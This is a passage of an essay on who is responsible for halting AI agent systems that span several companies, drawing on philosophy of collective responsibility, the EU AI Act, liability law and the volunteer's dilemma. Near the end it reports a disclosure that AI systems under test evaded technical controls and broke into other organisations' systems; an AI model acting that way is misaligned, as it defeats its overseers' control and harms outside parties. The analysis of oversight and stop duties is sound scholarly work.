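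Now suppose that the tool company will freeze the retailer's account only if an engineer at each company approves. Both engineers see the repeated orders and could approve within seconds, but neither does. Each can truthfully say that approving alone would not have frozen the account. The possibilities for the retailer's engineer are as follows.

| Retailer's engineer | Tool company's engineer | Does the run continue? | Is the retailer's engineer a cause of that? |
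|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds | Withholds | Yes | Yes |
| Withholds | Approves | Yes | Yes |
| Approves | Withholds | Yes | No |
| Approves | Approves | No | No |

One refusal is enough to keep the system running, so a retailer's engineer who withholds approval is a cause of the run's continuing whether the tool company's engineer approves or refuses. Withholding therefore has an avoidance potential of zero, and approving has an avoidance potential of two. Even if the tool company's engineer was certain to refuse, approving would score one and withholding would score zero. The same reasoning applies to the tool company's engineer, so each is responsible for the run's continuing as long as it was reasonable to ask him or her to approve.

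Someone might object that this makes the engineers care about avoiding blame instead of about the water, since approving changes nobody's deliveries if the other engineer is going to refuse. That is true of the case as described, but it leaves out the obvious option of calling the other engineer. If the game includes that call, each engineer can do something that might stop the orders. Braham and van Hees accept that the choice of game affects the verdict and that whoever chooses the game has to justify the choice.

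The formal theory also leaves open what counts as reasonable. A driver who hands over his car to an armed carjacker is not responsible if the carjacker then uses it to rob a bank, because nobody could fairly demand that the driver risk his life. An engineer who risks only an awkward meeting has no such defence. An engineer who would certainly lose her job is somewhere in between.

A more serious limitation is that the analysis assumes people know their own options, everyone else's, and the result of each combination, and are unsure only of what the others will do. That assumption fits the two engineers, but the parties in a stopping gap often lack this knowledge of options and results, as the tool company's staff did.

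### When nobody is responsible

A responsibility void occurs when several people's actions produce an outcome for which none of them is individually responsible. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, accept that voids can occur and give a simple example. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither could have made a choice with a better chance of success.

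Two engineers could miss each other in the same way. Suppose they agreed to confer before any freeze but never settled on a channel, and when the night comes, one waits in a shared chat while the other waits on a phone line. An inquiry that starts with that night leaves a responsibility void, but one that starts a month earlier includes whoever should have written down the channel. In their 2009 paper, Braham and van Hees make a similar point about a committee member who votes against a bad decision. She may look innocent if we consider only the vote, but less so if it could not have taken place without her agreeing to join the committee.

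Mistaken beliefs can also produce voids. Suppose either engineer could freeze the account alone, but each does nothing because they are sure the other is dealing with it. If their certainty is justified, neither is responsible on this theory, because neither has any reason to think that acting would reduce their chance of contributing to the harm. But an engineer who believes there is even a small chance that the other is asleep does have such a reason, so the excuse fails. People who work on call know that colleagues miss alerts, so they can seldom be justifiably certain. The certainty would be justified if the alert system had wrongly reported that the other engineer had started the freeze. Braham and van Hees once argued that voids of this kind were too peculiar to worry about in committees, but they now concede that the argument is not very convincing in other settings.

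The best-known example of a responsibility void comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Three workers must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works, and whether the loss of pay is bearable, and they buy the device if all three questions get a majority. Each worker votes no on a different question and so opposes the purchase, but every question passes two to one and the workers lose the pay. Pettit concludes that the group can be responsible here even though no member is.

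The example also applies to halting. Suppose three managers at the retailer let the night's run continue if separate majorities agree that the orders are genuine, that the warehouse has room, and that the company can afford the orders. If each manager rejected a different one of these claims, all three could think the run should stop, and the procedure would still keep it going.

For Braham and van Hees, whether this is a void depends on whether we can reasonably expect a member to vote against their honest opinion on one question to get the right result overall. If we can, all three are responsible. In their later paper they treat such voting as reasonable, but in the earlier one they were more hesitant about questions of fact, especially when the voters are on the committee as experts. That hesitation seems right for the managers, because a company does not want its warehouse manager to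 report that a half-empty warehouse is full. But any of the three could have told the others that the run should stop, and a manager who kept quiet about that bears some responsibility.

Braham and van Hees also prove a theorem in the later paper. If a decision procedure can never produce a void, and everyone who is responsible for any feature of the outcome is always responsible for the same features, then one person must be able to force any outcome, whatever the others do. Without such a dictator, there will sometimes be either voids or "fragmentation", where different people answer for different aspects of what happened. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation.

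The theorem doesn't show that only a dictator can secure a clear answer about who failed to stop a system, because its proof assumes at least three possible outcomes and a choice between halting and continuing has only two. When both engineers refused the freeze, they were responsible for exactly the same thing, and neither was a dictator. The theorem becomes relevant when there is a third option, such as pausing the ordering programs and leaving everything else running. Someone who held out for that pause might be responsible for the lack of a full halt but not for the continued orders. A person who can always force a halt but cannot force the run to continue is also not a dictator in the theorem's sense.

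### Whether learning machines are a special case

Thompson developed his tests for human organisations, while Matthias's responsibility gap is supposed to come from the machine itself. Several philosophers doubt that this gap exists. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard opposes both the pessimists who want to scale back AI because of the gap and the optimists who want to bridge it, since both assume it exists.

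Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allows that responsibility gaps may exist and asks when they would arise. He imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle that she cannot control or predict once it sets off. She makes no effort to anticipate the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, however autonomous the vehicle was. A gap could therefore arise only where everybody took proper care. Königs complains that those who believe in gaps have not specified what conduct the machine's autonomy is supposed to excuse. He also thinks that gaps, if they exist, would not encourage recklessness, because reckless people would still be blameworthy.

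Deploying a system with no working way to stop it looks clearly careless. But Königs gives his vehicle a single designer, builder and operator to keep the problem of many hands out of the example. He expects some of his conclusions to carry over to that problem. Others may not, because the ten-minute rule and the 8 a.m. confirmation were each careful enough on their own. His argument about negligence applies only if somebody is responsible for checking the two together.

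Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that responsibility does not require control at the moment of harm. If a driver with epilepsy knows that a seizure is possible and injures a cyclist during one, the driver is responsible for having taken the risk, just as a driver who neglects the brakes is. They argue that the same is true of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon.

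Lauwaert and Oimann treat the problem of many hands as a separate matter of finding out who is responsible and for how much. Many people were responsible when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers were also at fault. Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. That concession matters little for halting, because an engineer can foresee that someone may need to stop a system without foreseeing which harm it will do.

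Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that too many people are responsible when an AI system causes harm. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the parents an answer, and it would be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against harms of that type. When an AI system does damage, most of the people who build, test, regulate and use it will meet this condition. Each can be fully answerable without being solely answerable, so adding more people does not make anyone less answerable. In practice, though, nobody can question them all, and picking out a few seems arbitrary.

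Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that Königs cannot both allow that responsibility gaps exist and tell people not to worry about them, because a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Even if this is right about what the words mean, it does not show whether any gaps exist. A critic of Kiener can object that the responsibility people find missing concerns blame, and that owing an explanation is too weak to count. Kiener answers that the critic must then explain why we would still need blame once people reliably answered to those they had harmed. He also allows blame where the answers reveal a fault.

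Kiener's abundance has a different weakness when applied to stopping, because a stopping gap can exist even when many people are answerable. In the morning the retailer might have dozens of people across four companies to question about the water, and every one of them might owe an answer, yet nobody may have been able to halt the orders at three.

### When blame falls short of the harm

Even under Thompson's tests, as he concedes, everyone's fair shares of the blame add up to less than the harm. The people who directly cause a disaster are often no more culpable than their superiors, and sometimes less, while each of the superiors' errors is small beside the damage. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) reports that other philosophers have found the same shortfall in the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Mount Erebus air crash. Individuals were responsible in both cases, but on the leading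 theories their joint responsibility did not cover all the harm. Thompson responds to the shortfall by turning from past outcomes to the future design of organisations.

The shortfall comes from comparing the blame that individuals deserve with the harm that occurred, but a duty to stop does not depend on that comparison. The night engineer can have the whole duty to freeze the account even though other people wrote the rules, chose the models and set the restarts. Having caused little of the trouble does not reduce the duty, just as a lifeguard's duty does not depend on having pushed anyone in. The duty also stays whole when a second engineer comes on shift with the same controls. If both fail to act, each has failed in that duty, even if the blame they deserve is far less than the harm.

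A duty to stop a system depends on having the power to stop it. Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, observes that engineers can use "technology" or "the organization" to avoid responsibility, much as other people use the gods or fate. He argues that they wrongly assume the facts of a situation settle who is responsible, when people can also take responsibility on themselves. This is a useful reply to someone who could halt a system but would rather leave it to somebody else. But volunteering does not give engineers controls they lack. If a freeze needs two approvals, each engineer can have a duty to approve it and to press the other to do so, but neither can have a duty to bring it about alone. Similarly, an engineer at Provider A who offers to watch over the retailer's orders still cannot freeze the retailer's account. This engineer can be obliged, at most, to suspend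 Provider A's model and keep calling the retailer until someone answers.

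## The case that organisations should answer, and what the law says

An engineer at Provider A who can suspend one model but only telephone about the rest is a poor candidate to answer for the whole ordering system. A company seems a better candidate, because it signs the contracts, owns the accounts and draws up the on-call rotas, and it is still there after the engineer who chose the restart settings has changed jobs. Anyone who wants organisations to answer has to show that a company can be responsible at all, and explain what happens when a system runs across several companies. Courts have long treated companies as responsible, whatever philosophers conclude, but systems that run across several companies are a difficulty for the law too.

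### Pettit's conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* quotes the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called collective responsibility "barbarous" because it blames people for what others did. Later critics are milder, but many object that a group has no mind and so cannot form an intention or make a morally faulty choice.

Philip Pettit, who devised the case of the three workers and the safety device, answered this objection in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). He set three conditions that an agent must meet to be "fit to be held responsible" for a choice:

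1. The choice is morally significant, because the options differ in how good or right they are.
2. The agent can judge the options in those terms and has access to the evidence it needs.
3. The agent has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgment.

A toddler who pulls a plug out of the wall fails the second condition, and a night engineer whose console has frozen fails the third. A company deciding whether to halt a harmful run clearly meets the first, so the dispute is about the other two. To meet the second, the company has to form judgments of its own. Pettit's voting paradox shows why those judgments can't simply be whatever most of the relevant people in the company think.

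### Three monitors and one run

Suppose the retailer appoints three people to monitor its ordering system at night. They must stop a run if it is both out of bounds and likely to do serious harm. One night they answer as follows.

| Monitor | Is the run out of bounds? | Is serious harm likely? | Stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

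Each monitor's vote follows from his or her own two answers, so none of them has reasoned badly. But if the company adopts every majority view, it holds that the run is out of bounds, that serious harm is likely, that it must stop any run that meets both conditions, and that it need not stop this one.

The company could avoid the contradiction by polling the monitors only on whether to stop, and the run would then continue. It could instead poll them only on the two grounds and apply the rule to the results. The run would then stop, although two of the three monitors would have voted to continue. Voting on the grounds can also keep a run going, as it did for the three managers who all thought a run should stop.

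A company that has to act consistently for months will therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. Pettit concludes that its judgments are its own, in the sense that nobody can infer them directly from what the members think. If the members also put moral questions on the agenda, the company can meet his second condition.

The voting rule also affects how often runs are halted. Suppose each of three monitors answers each question correctly four times in five, and their mistakes are independent. If a run is both out of bounds and dangerous, each monitor has a 64 per cent chance of detecting both, and a majority vote on stopping will halt the run about 70 per cent of the time. Separate majorities on the two grounds will halt it about 80 per cent of the time, but they also produce slightly more needless halts. If a run is out of bounds but harmless, separate majorities will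 halt it 9 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a vote on stopping. Both methods miss more dangerous runs if the monitors share blind spots, as three copies of one model probably would.

If the run continues and does harm, B and C may each have made an honest mistake about one question. A majority answered each question correctly, but the company used a voting rule that ignored those majorities. That looks more like the company's fault than B's or C's, although some manager presumably chose the rule.

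### Whether the company or the employee has control

Pettit's third condition, control, raises a different doubt because a company acts only through people. If an employee leaves a run going, the employee seems to have all the control. Pettit compares the company to water boiling in a sealed flask. One molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company has control if it has arranged things so that one employee or another will carry out its decision. Both can then be responsible, the employee for carrying out the decision and the company for ensuring that somebody would.

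By this standard, the retailer lacked control over halting at three in the morning because it had not arranged for anyone to do it, but it did have control when it drew up the rota. Other companies may lack control even over their own arrangements. If the tool company is a subsidiary whose parent forbids it to freeze a paying customer's account without head office approval, its staff can conclude that an account should be frozen but be unable to freeze it. Some of the responsibility then moves to the parent.

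Pettit gives a practical reason for holding companies responsible as well as their employees. The employees may all have reasonable excuses, such as pressure or ignorance. If the company can't be held responsible either, people have an incentive to organise their business so that everyone always has an excuse.

Critics reply that punishing a company is either redundant or unfair, because the punishment eventually falls on people, whether shareholders, employees who forgo a pay rise, or customers who pay higher prices. If those people deserve it, the law could punish them directly, and if they do not, it should leave them alone. Shareholders profit when a company does well, so it is fair for them to share the cost of compensation, but that is hardly a reason to blame them. These critics would rather impose a legal duty on the people inside a company who are best able to change its procedures,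 and punish them if they neglect it.

This is a serious objection to corporate punishment, but a much weaker one to corporate duties. A rule that the retailer must always have someone on shift who can halt the system punishes nobody. The retailer has to pay some salaries, but its shareholders have no obvious grounds for complaint.

### Bovens and Thompson on corporate accountability

What Bovens calls the corporate model appeals to courts and regulators because it avoids the problem of many hands. Many organisations have their own legal status, so a court can hold the organisation itself to account without working out which official did what. With the retailer's system, nobody would need to establish which engineer set the restart rule, or whether the person who approved it had read it. The model also rests on the assumption that an organisation will learn from being called to account, as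 a person might, and change its behaviour.

Bovens doubts that it reliably does. Outside norms do not automatically reach the people doing the work, and when they do, other objectives tend to outweigh them. If a court fined the retailer for a runaway system but the managers kept the same purchasing targets, the next night engineer would have as much reason to hesitate before stopping the system as the previous one had. Sanctions may also come too late or hurt innocent people along with guilty ones. Some organisations cannot pay, or threaten to go into liquidation. This problem could be common with AI agents, since a company with a dozen staff and few assets can supply a component to hundreds of large businesses.

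Public bodies are even harder to sanction. When Bovens wrote in 2005, most European countries exempted them from criminal liability. The UK, France and the Netherlands made an exception for some local bodies, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted criminal liability for central government too. Where a public body did pay a penalty, the money came from the public treasury. A ministry that deployed a harmful system would have risked less punishment than a retailer that did the same.

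Thompson accepts that courts can fine organisations and that the public can condemn them. He objects to holding only organisations responsible: "It is the 'only' that is objectionable." If the company alone answers, its members are either all to blame or all excused, however much each of them did. An engineer who ignored an alert is judged the same as one who argued for a halt, and neither learns much from it. Thompson also doubts that it matters much in practice whether a company is a moral agent. Courts can fine it either way, and even if it is one, individual people still have to bear the cost and carry out the reforms.

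His point is hard to dispute when it comes to stopping a system, because a company with a duty to do so still needs a person to operate the controls. But a corporate duty has one advantage over a purely personal one, since the company has to find someone else if the night engineer resigns or falls ill.

### Several companies with no common decision

All of this concerns a single company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders of collective responsibility usually confine it to groups with well-ordered decision procedures, such as corporations and nations, because these groups have something like a governing board that can decide and act for them. The retailer, the two model providers and the tool company each have such a procedure, but the four have no shared one.

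If different companies had to answer the monitors' two questions, no majority would form on either. An analyst at Provider A might conclude that the run is out of bounds because the contract does not allow so many automated negotiations. A clerk at the supplier might notice thirty times the usual order for water and expect heavy losses. The two would never speak, and nobody would count their votes. Inside one company an investigator could at least criticise the voting rule, but separate companies would have no such rule and nothing that counts as their joint judgment.

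The philosopher Larry May has a looser test for collective action. The members' relations must let each of them act in ways that none could alone, and some members must have authority to present their actions as those of the whole group. The four companies meet the first condition, since the retailer could not run its system without the others, but they meet the second only if a contract authorises one of them to act for all. They could draft such a contract quickly, but agreeing on who pays for a mistaken halt might take longer.

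The companies may have an obligation to try to organise themselves. In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held argued that even a set of strangers, such as passengers in an underground carriage, can be responsible for failing to organise themselves when they plainly need to. The companies had months to do this, rather than the seconds Held's passengers have. But her argument is much weaker where agents from different companies find each other through an open protocol, because the companies may not know that their agents are interacting.

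Pettit thinks people can treat groups the way parents treat teenagers, as a little more responsible than they are, in the hope that they will grow into it. A regulator might treat the companies behind a shared system as one party to encourage them to set up a joint incident desk. Until they did, the regulator would have no shared contact. It is simpler to choose one company and make it answerable for arranging the rest, and EU law partly does this.

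### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Its most demanding rules cover high-risk systems, which include those for hiring, credit scoring and border control, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary purchasing system is not high-risk, so these rules would not have obliged anyone to stop the water orders. Suppose instead that the retailer uses the same models and orchestrator to screen job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

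Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must make stopping the system possible, but Article 14 does not oblige anyone to stop it.

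Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and must monitor how the system works. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A serious risk that the screening system was rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity would probably qualify, but six thousand cases of water would not.

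Together these provisions come close to filling a stopping gap. The stop control provides the means, monitoring provides at least some of the knowledge, the overseers have the authority, and the deployer has the duty. The retailer would be both provider and deployer, because a company that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider. If a court treated the orchestrator, the two models and all their programs as one AI system, the retailer would have to build a control that reached every part and suspend use when the danger arose.

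That would be nearly a duty to halt the whole system, though it might fall slightly short because suspending use is not obviously the same as ending all running work and preventing a restart. The retailer could stop submitting applications while background programs kept scoring those already received. A court might well decide that this was not a real suspension, but the text is unclear on this point.

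The duty in Article 26 covers less once a system extends beyond one company. Suppose the retailer's system sends its shortlist to a recruitment agency's agent, which gets a third company's agent to check references. The retailer must suspend its own system, and the agency must suspend its agent if that also counts as a high-risk system, but neither has to stop the other's. The Act defines providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but has no definition for whoever is in charge of a combination that nobody designed.

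Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. Deployers can take on a provider's obligations in this way, as Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. If the retailer bought a general office assistant and used it to rank job applicants, it could not argue that the stop control was the seller's responsibility.

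Under the same article, companies that supply models, tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Most free and open-source tools are exempt. The retailer could use such an agreement to obtain an emergency freeze from the tool company, and would have a good argument that Article 14 makes one necessary. Article 25 therefore identifies a company that must make stopping possible and gives it some leverage over its suppliers, but creates no duty to stop anything. Because the retailer makes a separate agreement with each supplier, Provider A and the tool company need not agree on anything with each other, even though in the example of the water orders one had the knowledge needed to stop them and the other had the means.

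Under Article 20, providers must also immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall their system, as appropriate, if they have reason to think it does not comply with the Act. If the system runs on the provider's own servers, disabling it could actually stop it, but not any other system.

None of this is in force for high-risk systems yet. The main rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the sections containing Articles 14, 20, 25 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the retailer's applicant screening, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Luxembourg business federation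 FEDIL lists human oversight and automatic logging among the postponed obligations.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone worried about multi-company systems could share her frustration for the opposite reason, because delaying the rules until 2027 will not make it clearer who must suspend what.

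The EU already has some power over the models. Mills notes that the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from August 2026. Where necessary, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power also reaches only one part of the system, because if Provider A had to withdraw its model, the retailer's orchestrator would switch to Provider B.

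### Liability after the damage

Most other rules apply only after someone has suffered harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others under national law.

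Suppose one company builds a home-heating agent using another company's model. A defect in the model makes the agent run the boiler all night, and a burst pipe does €9,000 of damage to a house. The owner can claim the whole €9,000 from either company. If the model's maker has gone bankrupt, the company that built the agent bears the entire loss. This solves much of the problem of many hands for the owner, who does not have to work out each company's share of the blame.

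The directive also allows for harm caused by a combination of products. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will connect to it. Two timing rules that are each sensible alone could therefore make a product defective if they clash. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

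The directive creates liability after harm occurs but does not oblige any of the companies to stop the boiler. A company that might have to pay for everyone's mistakes has a motive to arrange a shutdown, or at least to choose its partners carefully. That motive is weak in the retailer's case because the directive protects only individuals, against injury, damage to property that is not purely professional, and loss of personal data. A company that has bought too much water must rely on its contracts and on national law.

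In the United States, liability for AI agents depends mainly on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which varies from state to state. Specialists disagree about how well it works for AI agents. Rossini wrote about its gaps for Just Security in December 2026. In the same publication, Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) also finds gaps, and calls for changes that would make AI companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

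Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is less troubled and argues that AI mostly fits traditional tort law. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* lists his two exceptions as complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. A system with forty running copies of two companies' models is complex on any reasonable definition, so his conclusion about ordinary agents may not extend to it.

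Someone suing over such a system would probably argue that its design was defective. In its guide *Agentic AI Part II*, the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible and whether the developer properly considered the risks of autonomous operation. If nobody could halt the system, the claimant would have a strong case on both points, since a shared halt record costs very little. The guide adds that developers may also face claims for failing to warn about an agent's limitations.

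The claimant would still have to find the right defendant. An article in Lawfare argues that developers should be liable because AI's opacity makes it hard for anyone else to detect or repair defects. It adds that a doctor who relies on an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate should share the blame with its developer. The user's share may be larger when the failure is not halting the system, because anyone on duty at the retailer can see the same order repeated thirty times, even though only Provider A can repair the fault in its model.

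American courts can make several wrongdoers jointly liable for one harm, though states differ on when. Srinivasan thinks this could work in theory for chains of agents, but that claimants will seldom have the evidence. They would need a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff between agents, and most multi-agent systems do not keep one. Without it, the court has no basis for dividing the fault. A deployer may not even know which other agents its agent called on.

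American tort law contains something like a duty to stop. In general, a bystander has no duty to rescue a stranger, so the tool company's staff could watch another company's system misbehave without breaking the law. But under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm has a duty to take reasonable care to prevent or reduce it, even if the original conduct was blameless. A company whose agent had begun interfering with hospital equipment could not simply leave the agent running. The duty belongs to whoever created the risk and requires only reasonable care, which in a large system may mean stopping one part and warning everyone else. Courts usually enforce the duty later, by awarding damages.

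California nearly went further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. Even a full shutdown would have covered only the models and derivatives that the developer itself controlled, not the retailer's orchestrator or another company's model.

### Singapore and the limits of existing law

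Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which advises organisations to limit in advance what agents can reach and do, keep people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. Its recommendations include deciding which actions need a person's approval, agreeing on responsibilities with outside suppliers, and planning how to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

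That last recommendation addresses stopping more directly than most liability law does. But it covers only an organisation's own agents, which are one part of a multi-company system, and it is not legally binding. A court might still use the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that existing law can deal with many of the mistakes AI agents make, and that the harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control.

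A Singapore case about much simpler programs supports the first half of this. In April 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused automated trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. Quoine's staff discovered and reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2, a trading firm that had gained from them, sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that the contracts were binding and that Quoine had broken its own terms by cancelling them. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges considered what its programmer had known, because a program cannot know anything. On similar reasoning the retailer would probably have to pay for its water, because whoever programmed the supplier's 8 a.m. confirmations did not know that the retailer's system would treat silence as a refusal.

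Quoine was held liable for reversing completed trades, even though it did so to undo an obvious error. Pausing new trades is less drastic, but the tool company would still want a clear contractual right to freeze the retailer's account before doing so. Without that right, a company that can stop a system takes a legal risk by stopping it, and may take none by waiting.

Chesterman's example of the harder kind is OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that AI systems under test had evaded technical controls and broken into other organisations' systems. When agents go beyond anything a person delegated to them, damages are a poor remedy while the harm is still continuing. A victim could ask a court for an emergency injunction, which would create a duty to stop where none existed. But an injunction binds the parties it names and those acting with them, so the victim would have to know whom to name,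 and an order against Provider A alone would stop only one model.

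## How the number of stops needed changes who could have acted

Whether any one party could have prevented the harm depends on the halting threshold, the number of separate parties who must each act before the whole system stops. If the system keeps running after any one company withdraws, no single party could have prevented the harm, which supports the view that no one answers for it. That view is harder to hold if one company could have stopped the whole system alone.

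Suppose the retailer, Provider A, Provider B, the tool company and the supplier each have a stop switch. Any of the five can stop the whole system if the threshold is one, but if it is five, they must all act, and any one of them can keep the system running by doing nothing.

### How close each party was to deciding the outcome

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern measure responsibility in degrees. Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six votes was decisive. If the winner gets all eleven, no single vote was decisive, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped cause the victory. They define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that party's choice decisive. In the 6–5 election, k is 0, so each of the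 winner's voters has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides first, so each voter has degree 1/6. Anyone who was not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose the halting threshold is t and nobody acts. Provider A's inaction would be decisive if t − 1 of the others had used their switches, because A's switch would then be the last one needed. So k is t − 1, and Provider A's degree of responsibility for the run's continuing is 1/t. The same is true of the other four providers, so each provider's degree is 1 at a threshold of one, 1/3 at three, and 1/5 at five.

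When five stops were needed, no party could have prevented the outcome alone. People who think no one answers for the outcome have this case in mind. Any party could have prevented it when one stop was enough, and the difficulty then is that no particular party had to.

The degrees change once somebody acts. If stopping the system takes three switches and only the retailer and Provider A use theirs, each of the remaining three parties has degree 1, because any one of them could have stopped it by acting too. The two that acted have degree 0.

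The five degrees add up to 5 at a threshold of one and to 5/3 at a threshold of three, so they are not shares of the blame. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, since a voter has degree 1 in both a 1–0 election and a 100–99 election. Still, the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility, according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016).

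Engineers can use the same measure for fault tolerance. If a service has three interchangeable suppliers, each has degree 1/3 for keeping it going, and the service survives the loss of any two. Engineers want this when the losses are accidents, but the service also survives if two suppliers deliberately cut it off because it is doing harm. When the retailer's engineers set up Provider B as a backup, they raised the number of model providers who must act from one to two, probably without thinking of it as a decision about halting.

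### When one stop is enough

When one stop is enough, each party may leave the job to somebody else. The sociologist Diekmann modeled this as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) and connected it with the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described among bystanders. Any of the n players can act, and a player who does loses c. If nobody acts, every player loses b, which is more than c. Each player would prefer somebody else to act, but would rather act than have nobody do it.

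*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) sets out the standard solution, in which every player acts with the same probability p. Players will choose at random only if they lose the same amount on average by acting as by waiting. A player who acts loses c for certain. A player who waits loses b if none of the other n − 1 players acts, which has probability (1 − p)^(n−1). Setting the two average losses equal gives c = b(1 − p)^(n−1). The chance that nobody acts, (1 − p)^n, is therefore (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

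If a halt costs whoever orders it €1,000, and a runaway night costs each party €10,000, then c/b is 0.1. A party on its own would always act. With two parties, each acts 90 per cent of the time, and nobody acts 1 per cent of the time. With five, each acts 44 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 5.6 per cent. With ten, that chance is 7.7 per cent. So in this model, giving more parties a switch makes a failure to halt more likely, but the chance never reaches 10 per cent.

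The calculation assumes that the players choose once, at the same moment, without talking. It also assumes that they all face the same cost and the same loss, know this, and care only about their own results. The assumption of equal losses does not fit the retailer's system. The tool company loses nothing when the retailer buys too much water, and may earn a little more from renting out its machines, so it would never act if it cared only about its own results.

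The assumption that everyone acts with the same probability matters even more. The game also has n other equilibria, in each of which one player acts and the rest rely on it. If everyone knows that Provider A is the one who acts, nobody else will, so Provider A has a reason to act and the system always stops. This argument for naming someone in advance does not depend on blaming or punishing anyone.

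### What people do when someone has to volunteer

Experiments support only half of the theory, according to a short review in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025). Individuals tend to volunteer less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups are not usually more likely to end up without a volunteer.

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested groups of two to twelve people in a game where one volunteer was enough. Volunteering cost a quarter of what each player stood to lose if nobody did, so in theory the chance of having no volunteer should have risen from 6 per cent in pairs to 22 per cent in groups of twelve. *Application*, a statistical re-analysis of their data, estimates that people volunteered 67 per cent of the time in pairs and 20 per cent of the time in groups of twelve, which implies no volunteer in about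 11 per cent of pairs and 7 per cent of the largest groups. Goeree and colleagues explain the difference from theory by assuming that people's choices are partly random. If each of twelve people might volunteer even when it doesn't seem worthwhile, at least one probably will.

Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups, with 648 people who each played once for money. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid €5 or €8. A third of the groups of three had no volunteer at the lower cost, and 59 per cent had none at the higher cost. All sixteen larger groups, which ranged from 15 people to about 100, had at least one volunteer. She ran only one group of each of the two largest sizes at each cost, so there is little data on very large groups.

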